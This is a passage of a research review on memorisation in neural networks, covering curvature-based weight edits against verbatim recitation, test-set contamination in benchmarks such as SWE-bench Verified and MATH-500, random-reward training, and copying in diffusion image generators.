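The curvature edit almost eliminated exact recitation of the training passages, but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 20 per cent. The singular-value edit did about as well on all three measures, so curvature is not the only way to find weights involved in recitation. In a smaller, billion-parameter model, the curvature edit was better at suppressing quotations, leaving 27.7 per cent compared with 39.6 per cent for the singular-value edit.

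Some memorised text remained in the edited model. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the point at which the prompt began or ended, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect some to return after further training. In one sample the edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly, while in another it placed the Dursleys' Privet Drive home in London.

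### What the edited model could still do

The edit affected some abilities much more than others.

| Kind of task | Performance retained (%) | Example, accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 | Boolean expressions: 76.4, 81.2 |
| Questions with a source supplied | 93–99 | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0, 72.0 |
| Facts from memory | 74–86 | TriviaQA without the page: 78.0, 64.8 |
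| Mathematics | 66–74 | GSM8K word problems: 67.5, 44.7 |

Results on the two versions of TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, suggest that the edited model could still read and use a fact but had more trouble recalling it. When tested on facts about relations, such as which city is a country's largest, it did almost as well as before on the most common relations. Its accuracy fell much more on rarer ones, and fell by 78 per cent of its original value on naming a company's chief executive.

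This pattern fits the argument that rare facts depend most on memorisation. However, Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by how an earlier OLMo model represented them, which is only a rough guide to their frequency. Rare relations may also be harder to guess. A model that has partly lost the memorised answer can give a country's capital when asked for its largest city, but it has no comparable guess for the name of a chief executive.

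In mathematics, the edited model often reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. In one problem, like the unedited model, it worked out that three flocks of sheep had 20, 80 and 160 animals, but it then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. On the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark, accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent in mathematics but stayed at about 26 per cent in computer science.

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* connects the experiment to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might work better with less knowledge, if developers could keep what he calls the "cognitive core". The results on logic give this idea some support, but the edited model would be a worse assistant for anyone who relied on it for arithmetic or asked factual questions without supplying a source.

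### Memorised errors and memorised facts

Merullo and colleagues also applied their edit to an image classifier, which became more accurate on new images. They had trained the classifier on ImageNet with random labels on 10 per cent of the photographs. On the randomly labelled photographs, the edit cut the rate at which the classifier gave the memorised false label from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised the rate at which it gave the true label from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent.

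The edit raised accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper gives the starting figure as 68.7 per cent, which would reduce the gain from 4.7 to 3.0 points. A classifier trained without false labels reached 77.2 per cent, so the edit recovered at most about half of the accuracy lost to them.

The difference between the two experiments makes sense given what the network still knows after each edit. Removing a memorised error, such as the false label "dog" for a photograph of a cat, helps because the network can then answer correctly from its general knowledge of what cats look like. General knowledge can't replace a memorised fact such as the name of a chief executive, so removing it hurts.

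The edit ranks components only by how widely the model uses them, so it does not distinguish truth from falsehood. It could remove a true fact that came from one page and keep a false belief that thousands of websites repeat. Nobody planted false facts in the language model, so the experiment does not show whether the edit would also correct memorised errors in text.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, give a mathematical account of the trade-off in a simple linear model. Each training example has r useful features, which predict its label, and d random features, which only identify the example, like a barcode. Some of the labels are wrong, and the model uses the barcodes to fit them. Deleting the barcode features after training reduces the error on new, correctly labelled examples:

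reduction in error = label noise × d ÷ (n − r − d − 1)

Here n is the number of training examples, and label noise is the variance that wrong labels add. With 411 examples, 10 useful features and 100 barcode features, the reduction is 100/300 of the label noise, or one third. If every label is correct, the label noise is zero, so deletion brings no reduction.

But a curvature-based edit identifies barcodes by their weakness, and some useful features are also weak. A useful feature gets mixed up with the barcodes if its variance is less than 1 + √(d/(n − r)) times theirs, a factor of about 1.5 in this example. Removing weak directions then also removes useful information. The model does best with every direction kept when few labels are wrong, but removing some of the weak ones is better when many are wrong. Rare facts in a language model may be like these weak but useful features, though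 the linear model was not designed to represent them.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that removing correct memorised solutions can help. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a limited set of regression problems. The networks first learned to solve new problems, then memorised the training problems and got worse at new ones. When the researchers kept only the high-curvature directions in one of the layers, the networks did worse on the memorised problems but regained about half of the performance they had lost on new ones. The networks had apparently kept a general method that memorisation was hiding. The effect of removing a memory therefore depends more on whether the model has another way to reach the right answer than on whether the memory is correct.

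### Memories or narrow machinery?

The fact that the edit impairs factual recall and arithmetic does not prove that these abilities relied on memorised training examples. The edit removes whatever the model uses for only a few inputs, which can include specialised mechanisms that also work on inputs outside the training data. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do sums with thousands of narrow rules, each covering many sums that may not have appeared in training. Removing some of these rules would cause arithmetic mistakes without removing any memorised sum.

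Merullo and colleagues accept this possibility. They suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised directions whether or not the model has memorised the individual items. They also suggest that some of the removed weights could form precise and sophisticated structures. They did not compare sums that appeared in the training data with sums that did not.

In the paper's own measurements, curvature only partly separated the directions used for memorised text from those used for other text. At one layer, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text. The model therefore uses both groups of directions for both kinds of text, so removing the low-curvature ones will disturb some ordinary processing.

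General damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the lost facts. BalancedSubnet produced slightly higher perplexity than the curvature edit, but it retained 98 per cent of the original performance on TriviaQA and 97 per cent on PopQA, another test of factual recall, compared with 83 and 74 per cent for the curvature edit. BalancedSubnet also stopped nearly all recitation of training passages, so a model can stop reciting a large set of passages and still answer most factual questions.

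However, BalancedSubnet left 60 per cent of the quotations intact, so it may have preserved facts simply because it left most memorised content alone. The paper also reports a puzzling score of 0.268 for BalancedSubnet on the test of relations, compared with 74.855 for the unedited model and 64.390 for the curvature edit. Even if 0.268 means 26.8 per cent, BalancedSubnet lost far more of these facts than the curvature edit did. The score may be low because BalancedSubnet often made the model write nonsense on text it had memorised, or the figure may be a misprint.

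### Tests of the curvature method

No independent group appears to have published a full replication on a language model. A project called *K-FAC Memorization Suppression* set out to repeat the experiment on the smaller OLMo-2 model, but lists only expected results, based on the original paper.

The closest independent test is by Bernstein and colleagues, who calculated the curvature of each layer exactly instead of using K-FAC. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and added 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could only memorise. When they kept about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer, accuracy on real photographs was close to its maximum, but the network gave the memorised label for fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as they kept more directions,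 so they could not separate the two.

In a second test they gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of the photographs. Editing certain layers made the network give the true label for these photographs much more often than chance. But across the whole network, the method separated memorised labels from general knowledge only when they calculated the curvature from correctly labelled images. A developer who wants to remove unknown errors cannot easily meet this condition. Merullo and colleagues do not describe filtering out mislabelled images, and their classifier had a different architecture, so the condition may not apply everywhere.

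Work on image generators also suggests that curvature is an imprecise tool. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that average curvature is a good indicator of how much a diffusion model has memorised overall, but a poor guide to which images it will copy. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) supports the idea that networks store memorised details in directions unrelated to the main pattern, but acknowledges that recitation in language models may involve other mechanisms.

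### Stopping recitation without losing facts

The same fact can be stated in different words, so it should be possible to stop a model from copying a passage without making it forget the facts in the passage. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) looked for attention heads they could switch off without making a model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They switched off 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. The model then recited only 473 of the 5,540 passages it had previously recited from 32-token prompts, and its perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Switching off 729 randomly chosen heads instead raised perplexity to 146.8.

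Pruning heads looks better than the curvature edit, which increased perplexity. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report each pruned model's performance only on the kind of text they used to choose its heads, so the improvement may come from specialising in Wikipedia's style. They also did not ask the models factual questions. Low perplexity on an encyclopedia requires some knowledge of names and dates, but a model can predict most of the words without it.

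Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, target individual memorised passages. Because a neuron may contribute to several unrelated abilities, they change what it adds to the model's internal activity instead of switching it off. They make at most five such changes per passage, chosen to make particular words of the passage less likely. Of 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce, 24.5 per cent remained recoverable in at least one of 21 attempts, compared with 32.0 per cent for the closest earlier method.

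Hakimi and colleagues aim only to stop a model from reproducing a known passage after a known prompt, and do not claim to remove the underlying information. This is a weakness for privacy, since another prompt might still reveal a phone number, but it helps developers who want to preserve facts, provided that the edits do not affect other answers.

Developers can also move facts out of the weights. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that learns to look up facts in an external memory as it writes. When the researchers blocked these lookups, the model's factual precision fell substantially, which suggests that it relied on the memory for many facts. Correct answers still depended on stored facts, but a developer could remove one by deleting its entry, without retraining the model.

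## How far do memorised test questions distort measured reliability?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It can make the model look more reliable than it is because memorised test answers, unlike memorised facts, are useful only on the test.

Suppose a model has trained on 30 per cent of the questions in a test. It answers 95 per cent of those correctly and 60 per cent of the others, so its reported accuracy is

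0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 60 = 70.5 per cent

If the seen and unseen questions are equally hard, a user should expect the model to be right 60 per cent of the time, so the test overstates its accuracy by 10.5 points. Another model that has seen none of the questions and scores 65 per cent would rank lower, even though it is the better choice. Contamination can also make calibration look better than it is. If the model's average confidence is 95 per cent on seen questions and 80 per cent on unseen ones, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 20 = 14 points on the test, but 20 points in use.

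These errors are in the measurement, but the model itself may be no worse than one that never trained on the test. In Zhang and Emami's experiments, memorising test questions hardly affected accuracy on unseen ones, and the models Xie and colleagues trained even got better at new puzzles.

### Two faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI compiled in 2024 from an earlier benchmark. AI companies have widely used it to report progress. Each problem comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

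Flawed test problems can distort measured reliability even without memorisation. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem did not mention. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejected any correct solution that gave the function another name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

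The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which were difficult for o3. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark of 500. If no model could pass them without memorisation, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

The other reason is contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 try different prompts on three models, for up to 15 turns per problem, to elicit details that could have come only from training. All three produced some. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change to a line of code, including its line number, when the prompt identified the problem only by its catalogue number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix when given part of the problem's description.

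Contamination raises scores most where flawed tests would otherwise lower them, because a model that has memorised the original fix may produce a name that the tests require but the problem does not state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its chain of thought for one of them included the fact that version 4.1 of Django, a popular web framework, had introduced a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the problem did not clearly ask for. If all 31 solutions depended on such memorisation, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score. But OpenAI does not show that they all did, and knowledge of what changed in Django 4.1 could also help with real work on Django.

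OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so we cannot calculate a corrected score from its audit. The audit does show that a gain of a few points near the top of the scale is weak evidence of better programming.

### Learning from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more probable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Correct rewards raised the model's accuracy by 29.1 points, and random rewards, which should teach it nothing about mathematics, raised it by 21.4 points. Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo 2 models little or made them worse.

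Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the opening of each question and counted how often the greedy continuation matched the rest exactly. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which was about when 2 to the power 24 is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7.

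| Questions completed exactly (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 55.4 | 42.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

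AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench were released after the Qwen2.5 models, so the contrast between results on the old and new tests is strong evidence that the models had been trained on the old questions.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 questions correctly from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 72.2 per cent from the full text. Wu and colleagues contrast the 53.6 per cent with 2.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model got only 1.6 per cent right with the full questions. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions is a fairer comparison, with 15.0 per cent from partial questions and 43.6 per cent from full ones. Qwen still scores much higher on partial questions, but the gap is smaller. Qwen's score would not necessarily fall by 53.6 points on new questions, since it might be able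 to solve many of the memorised ones anyway.

To see whether random rewards help without contamination, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it was unstable and made no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

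Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, not from Qwen's mathematical skill. However, besides being new, their problems differ from those in MATH-500 in being long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333. Exact answers were so rare that they had to give partial credit for close ones. Random rewards might fail on such problems because the model is bad at them, whether or not it has memorised anything.

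Wu and colleagues recognise that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 is also adaptation to the prompt format. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 per cent with the standard chat format and 72.2 per cent without it. This difference of 21.6 points is almost the same as the gain from random rewards. Training could therefore raise the score just by helping the model handle the chat format, without improving its mathematics or its recall.

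### Contamination or existing skill?

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards improved accuracy on some tests where they could find no contamination. They used tests from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. On its Operation problems, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2 to 53.6 per cent, although the model could not complete any question from a partial prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, which gained nothing from random rewards on MATH-500, improved from 60.4 to 69.2 per cent on these problems. On tasks that the models rarely solved even in many attempts, random rewards mostly had no effect or worsened performance.

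These results suggest that the gains do not require contamination. *Mirage or Method?* instead attributes them to existing skills that a little training can bring out. Correct rewards still produced far better results, with Qwen reaching 82.4 per cent on the Operation problems.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues explain how random rewards work in a way that could fit either view. The training method limits how far it can move a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The lower limit is 0.68, and if the probability drops below it, training pushes it back up. For a token at 0.5, the limits of 0.4 and 0.6 are both within reach and their effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce tokens to which the model already gives a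 high probability, which could equally be part of a memorised answer or of a step the model is able to take.

Other researchers doubt that this bias matters much. *Checking the Checkers* cites a calculation that it is too small to carry a useful signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's attempts are already correct, so stronger models gain more. It also reports a gain for a Llama model outside the contaminated setting. But *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two versions of OLMo 2, taken from different points in its development, gained different amounts from training on identical attempts with identical random rewards, so the share of correct attempts cannot be the whole explanation. The review treats the question as open.

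In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After the model was trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama, both rose. Yan and colleagues compare the Qwen result with the over-memorisation that Ruan and colleagues found, although in that study the perplexity of unseen correct solutions rose.

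They then examined questions that the model got wrong before the training but right afterwards, treating these as memorised. When they restored the original weights in parts of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98 to 86 per cent. On LiveMathBench, the same change left accuracy at 70 per cent. They conclude that these layers trigger the recall of memorised answers and that later layers adapt to the signal.

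The experiment is good evidence that the layers contribute to the gain, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from recall. A model can start getting a question right because it has learned the answer format or reasons better, so a switch from wrong to right doesn't show that the model memorised the question. The selection also looks unstable, since the original model scored 78 per cent on questions it had supposedly got wrong. Yan and colleagues also count Minerva Math as contaminated. Restoring the layers lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 88 to 72 per cent, a larger fall than on MATH-500, yet Qwen could complete only one of the 272 Minerva Math questions when given the first 60 per cent of the question. The layers therefore seem to matter for at least some answers that show no sign of contamination.

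Contamination in Qwen is well established, so MATH-500 is a poor test of any new training method for that model. It is still uncertain how much of the gain from random rewards is due to this contamination.

### Rewriting the questions

Another way to look for inflated scores is to write new questions similar to the old ones. GSM1k (2024) did this for GSM8K's school-level word problems. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models, reported a consistent fall in accuracy, and interpreted this as a sign that the models could not really reason.

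*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of these models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A model that gets 80 of the 100 original questions right has a standard error of 4 points, so a fall of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance. Generating thousands of variants helps little, because they all come from the same 100 templates. The templates also weaken the argument from consistency, because if the original numbers happened to make these questions easy, every model would do worse on the variants, whether or not it had memorised the originals.

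The variants also contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question with the numbers 5 and 12 scores 0.70 + 1.08 = 1.78, while a version with 45 and 120 scores 1.65 + 2.08 = 3.73. When they adjusted for this score, the fall was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Making more mistakes with larger numbers is a real weakness, but it doesn't mean that a model memorised the original questions.

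They also changed the worked examples in the prompt. For five of the eight models, none of the four alternative prompts produced a significant fall. They were left with reliance on learned patterns as the only explanation for just two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters. With only 100 templates, a non-significant result also doesn't rule out a small fall.

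Small open models still do worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) found this for three of them, including Llama 3.1 8B. That model's score on GSM-Symbolic rose from 52.9 per cent to 79.6 per cent after extra training that focused on how the quantities in a problem relate to one another.

The best recent models seem much less sensitive to altered wording. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered AIME questions from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. On average, accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused to answer. Open models did much worse, and some scored zero on certain distorted versions. Open models did fairly well when the changes only substituted words, so their main difficulty may have been deciphering the questions.

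These small falls do not rule out that the leading models had memorised the questions. Scrambling a question without changing its meaning leaves the answer the same, so a model that can reconstruct the original question may still recall the answer. The altered famous puzzles are harder to answer from memory, because each change also makes the memorised answer wrong.

### How often detection fails

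The partial-question test can raise false alarms. Given 80 per cent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and 5 of the 100 in LiveMathBench, although neither test existed when the model was released. Competition questions often end in stock phrases, which a model can predict without having seen the question in training. Given 60 per cent, it completed none of the 130, so the false alarm rate for such questions at that length is probably below about 2.3 per cent, the upper limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval.

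Missed cases are a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B-Base 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question, and it completed 32.0 per cent of the questions. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba made by training the base model further, completed only 5.8 per cent. The further training had probably changed how the model continues a text without removing most of what it had stored. A tester with access only to the finished model would find less than a fifth as many matches as one testing the base model.

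Removing the questions that such a test detects will not correct a score. In the invented example at the start, suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the detector finds 18 per cent of the 300 that the model has seen. Removing those 54 questions leaves 246 seen and 700 unseen, and accuracy on the remainder is

(246 × 95 + 700 × 60) ÷ 946 = 69.1 per cent

The tester would report that the score hardly changed after decontamination, although the model's accuracy on new questions is still only 60 per cent.

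Yan and colleagues trained a probe to detect recall from Qwen's internal activity at layer 19. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of control questions. The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had switched from wrong to right, and 3 of 330 questions from four other benchmarks. When they weakened the neurons the probe relied on most, but only on flagged questions, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers.

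This is a low false alarm rate, but the probe may partly have learned to recognise the style of MATH-500. Testing that would require unseen questions in the same style. Nobody knows how many of the 128 questions the model had memorised, so the share of memorised questions that the probe missed is also unknown. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders who study commercial models cannot use it.

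OpenAI's interrogation method does not require the model's weights, but its false alarm rate is unknown because OpenAI did not report running it on problems written after the models' training. GPT-5 had the correct fix while it asked the questions, so it could have given away part of the answer, though OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases. A short fix can also be easy to guess from the problem. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation tests can raise false alarms too.

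### Private and dated tests

A test written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, so such tests avoid most of these detection problems. But the next model's training data may include them, and some are very small. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. New questions may also closely resemble older ones in the training data.

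A new test may be harder than an old one, so a drop in a model's score between them does not by itself measure contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 72.2 per cent on MATH-500 to 7.0 per cent on LiveMathBench, but the Llama model trained to follow instructions also fell, from 43.6 to 3.0 per cent. A model known to have seen neither test would help to separate the two causes. If it scored 5 points lower on the new test and the suspect model scored 15 points lower, contamination would explain about 10 points of the suspect model's drop, provided that the extra difficulty affected both models equally.

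Computer programs can generate an unlimited supply of new questions, but only of kinds they can also mark. Private tests can cover more varied work. OpenAI recommends them and cites GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. It acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. Private tests can still leak. If a tester sends the questions to a company's model over the internet, the company receives them and could later train on them. Outsiders also can't check a private test for the kinds of flaw that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

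OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Using its interrogation method, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But it later reported that the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and it audited that benchmark for flaws too. Better programming, contamination or both could explain such a fast rise, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

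## Do image and molecular generators show the same effects?

Diffusion models generate images or, in some chemistry software, the three-dimensional positions of atoms. They also copy training examples, even though their output isn't text. Researchers have studied whether the copies still appear when the prompt changes, where the network stores them, and how well the models perform on unfamiliar inputs.

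### Why most outputs are new

If a diffusion model minimised its training error exactly, each of its estimates of the clean image would be a weighted average of its training images. Apart from a rescaling of the images,

weight of a training image ∝ exp(−squared distance from the noisy image ÷ (2 × noise variance))

Suppose images have a single pixel, the training set contains the values 0 and 10, and the current noisy value is 4. With a noise variance of 25, the weights on 0 and 10 are about 60 and 40 per cent, so the estimate is about 4. With a noise variance of 1, the weight on 0 is more than 99.99 per cent, so the estimate is almost 0. Generation ends with very little noise, so this model would always finish on a training image.

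Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that a model that fitted its training data perfectly would avoid copying only if the number of training images grew exponentially with the number of pixels. Real models stop copying with far fewer images. To find out why, they trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

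The faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies appeared later, at a time that depended on the number of photographs:

steps before copying begins ≈ 300 × number of training images

A model trained on 1,000 photographs starts copying them after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 starts after about 3 million. A developer who stops training before copying starts gets good faces that are not copies. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying would start before the faces reached their best quality.

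Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks' tendency to learn smooth functions first. The smooth part of the estimate is close to what the network would learn from unlimited data. At low noise, the perfect estimate also jumps abruptly from one training image to the next. These jumps depend on the particular training images and take longer to learn when there are more images. In a simplified network that they analysed mathematically, the two parts correspond to two separate groups of learning speeds, and only the slower group depends on the size of the dataset.

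The delay before copying was proportional to the number of images even when networks processed the entire dataset at every step. A network with ten times as many images needed about ten times as many passes over each one before it copied them, so the delay can't be explained by networks seeing each image fewer times when the dataset is larger. Larger networks reached both stages sooner. In theory, a network would never copy, however long it trained, if the dataset was too large for it to represent all the jumps.

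The figure of 300 steps per image applies only to these experiments, in which Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 million parameters with a simpler optimiser than is usual for diffusion models. In tests on artificial data with the more common optimiser, both stages still appeared, but after far fewer steps.

The order of events matches what Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott found in small language models, which learned a grammar before they memorised sentences. However, the faces reached their best quality with no copying, which seems to conflict with Feldman's argument that good learners have to memorise rare examples. The conflict may not be real, because the quality score compares thousands of generated faces with thousands of real ones and would hardly change if a model failed to produce one rare kind.

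### Copies that vary in a few directions

An image generator can also copy part of a picture. It might produce the same sofa in the same room every time and vary only the colour of the fabric. A test that compares pixels may miss this.

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, describe such cases by their local dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still be one that the model could produce. Each independent constraint removes one direction:

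local dimension = number of values in the image − number of independent constraints

An exact copy has a local dimension of zero, because nothing about it can change. If only the shade of a sofa's fabric varies, from light to dark, the local dimension is one. The real data also have a local dimension near each image, which is the number of ways real images of that kind vary. Photographs of sofas differ in shape, lighting and background, so their local dimension is high.

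Ross and colleagues call their proposal the manifold memorisation hypothesis, after the mathematical term for a surface that can have any number of dimensions. It distinguishes two types of memorisation:

- In overfitting-driven memorisation, the model's local dimension is lower than that of the data. The sofa is an example, and more training data or a model that generalises better should help.
- In data-driven memorisation, the data themselves hardly vary at that point. A prompt for Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* allows very few correct images, so a model that has learned the data perfectly will still reproduce the print. To prevent this, a developer has to change the data.

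Comparing training error with test error cannot reveal the second type, because the model has learned the data correctly.

Duplicates are harder to classify. Ross and colleagues prove that if exact copies of an image turn up in random samples of the data, the data's local dimension at that image is zero, so they class duplication as data-driven. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) excludes duplicates from that category because they reflect biased sampling, and does not regard the rest of the category as undesirable memorisation. This distinction is useful because low local dimension can occur with or without storage of a particular image. A model that reproduces a photograph because a web crawler collected it 500 times has stored that image, while a model that draws a plain white square may not have stored any particular image.

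Ross and colleagues first tested the idea on points in a plane. Most of the data lay on a circle, some lay exactly at its centre, and by chance one training point on the circle had no close neighbours. The model produced near-copies of this isolated point, which was overfitting because the data there could vary along the circle. It also reproduced the centre, correctly, because the data there could not vary.

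They then generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled the likely copies by hand. The estimated local dimension was generally lower for copies than for other images. The exact copies mostly came from parts of the data with low dimension, which suggests that the data caused them. The partial copies came from parts where the data varied about as much as elsewhere, so the models were probably overfitting. But some simple images that were not copies also had low estimates, so the measure can give false positives.

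Ross and colleagues found similar results in Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, when they compared 86 images it had memorised with about 4,250 others. They could not estimate how much the real data varied at that scale, so they could not tell which type of memorisation was responsible. *Losing dimensions* (2024) found that a diffusion model's estimated dimension tends to fall smoothly as the training set shrinks, so a model may lose variety gradually before it produces exact copies.

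Low local dimension means low diversity almost by definition. A designer who asks for ten versions of the sofa advertisement will get the same picture in ten shades. The hypothesis therefore describes the problem well, but a low dimension is not separate evidence that memorisation reduces diversity. Sensitivity to rewording can't show that memorisation makes a language model brittle for the same reason.

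The effect of prompts follows from the same geometry. Adding a detail to a prompt adds constraints, so it can lower the data's local dimension but never raise it. Only one image may fit a long, specific caption. Ross and colleagues identified the words in such captions that contributed most to copying and had GPT-4 rephrase them. The generated images became less similar to the training images, and they fitted the caption better than when GPT-4 rephrased randomly chosen words. But the more words it rephrased, the further the images moved from the original request.

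Recitation in language models is similarly fragile, and in both cases the copy disappears more easily from the output than from the model.

### Searching for the stored image

Two methods try to delete a memorised image by removing a few weights. NeMo, from *Finding NeMo* (2024), looks for neurons that are unusually active when the model receives the image's caption. Wanda removes the weights that contribute most to the network's activity on that caption. Both methods assume that the model stores the image in a small, identifiable set of weights.

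In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 500 captions known to trigger copying. Hintersdorf had also led the work on NeMo. A text-to-image model first turns the caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. After removing the weights, Kowalczuk and colleagues adjusted the embedding in 50 small steps, each making the model better at reconstructing the memorised image. They counted an image as still memorised if at least one of ten attempts closely reproduced it.

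| Images still reproduced (%) | With the original caption | With an adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| v1.4 after NeMo | 20 | 99 |
| v1.4 after Wanda | 0 | 72 |
| v2.0 after NeMo | 6 | 100 |
| v2.0 after Wanda | 0 | 53 |

The unedited v1.4 reproduced 98 per cent of the images from their captions. Removing weights had therefore mostly broken the link between the captions and the images, and left the images in the model.

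A search that uses the target image might force a model to draw something it has never stored, just as optimised prompts can make a language model produce text written after its training. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked this with images that the model had not memorised. Fifty search steps reproduced at most 2 per cent of them, and reliable reproduction took more than 500. The contrast with the memorised images is good evidence that those were still stored. But an adjusted embedding need not correspond to any words, so someone typing prompts into a website might never produce one. The risk is greatest when people can download the model and adjust the embeddings directly.

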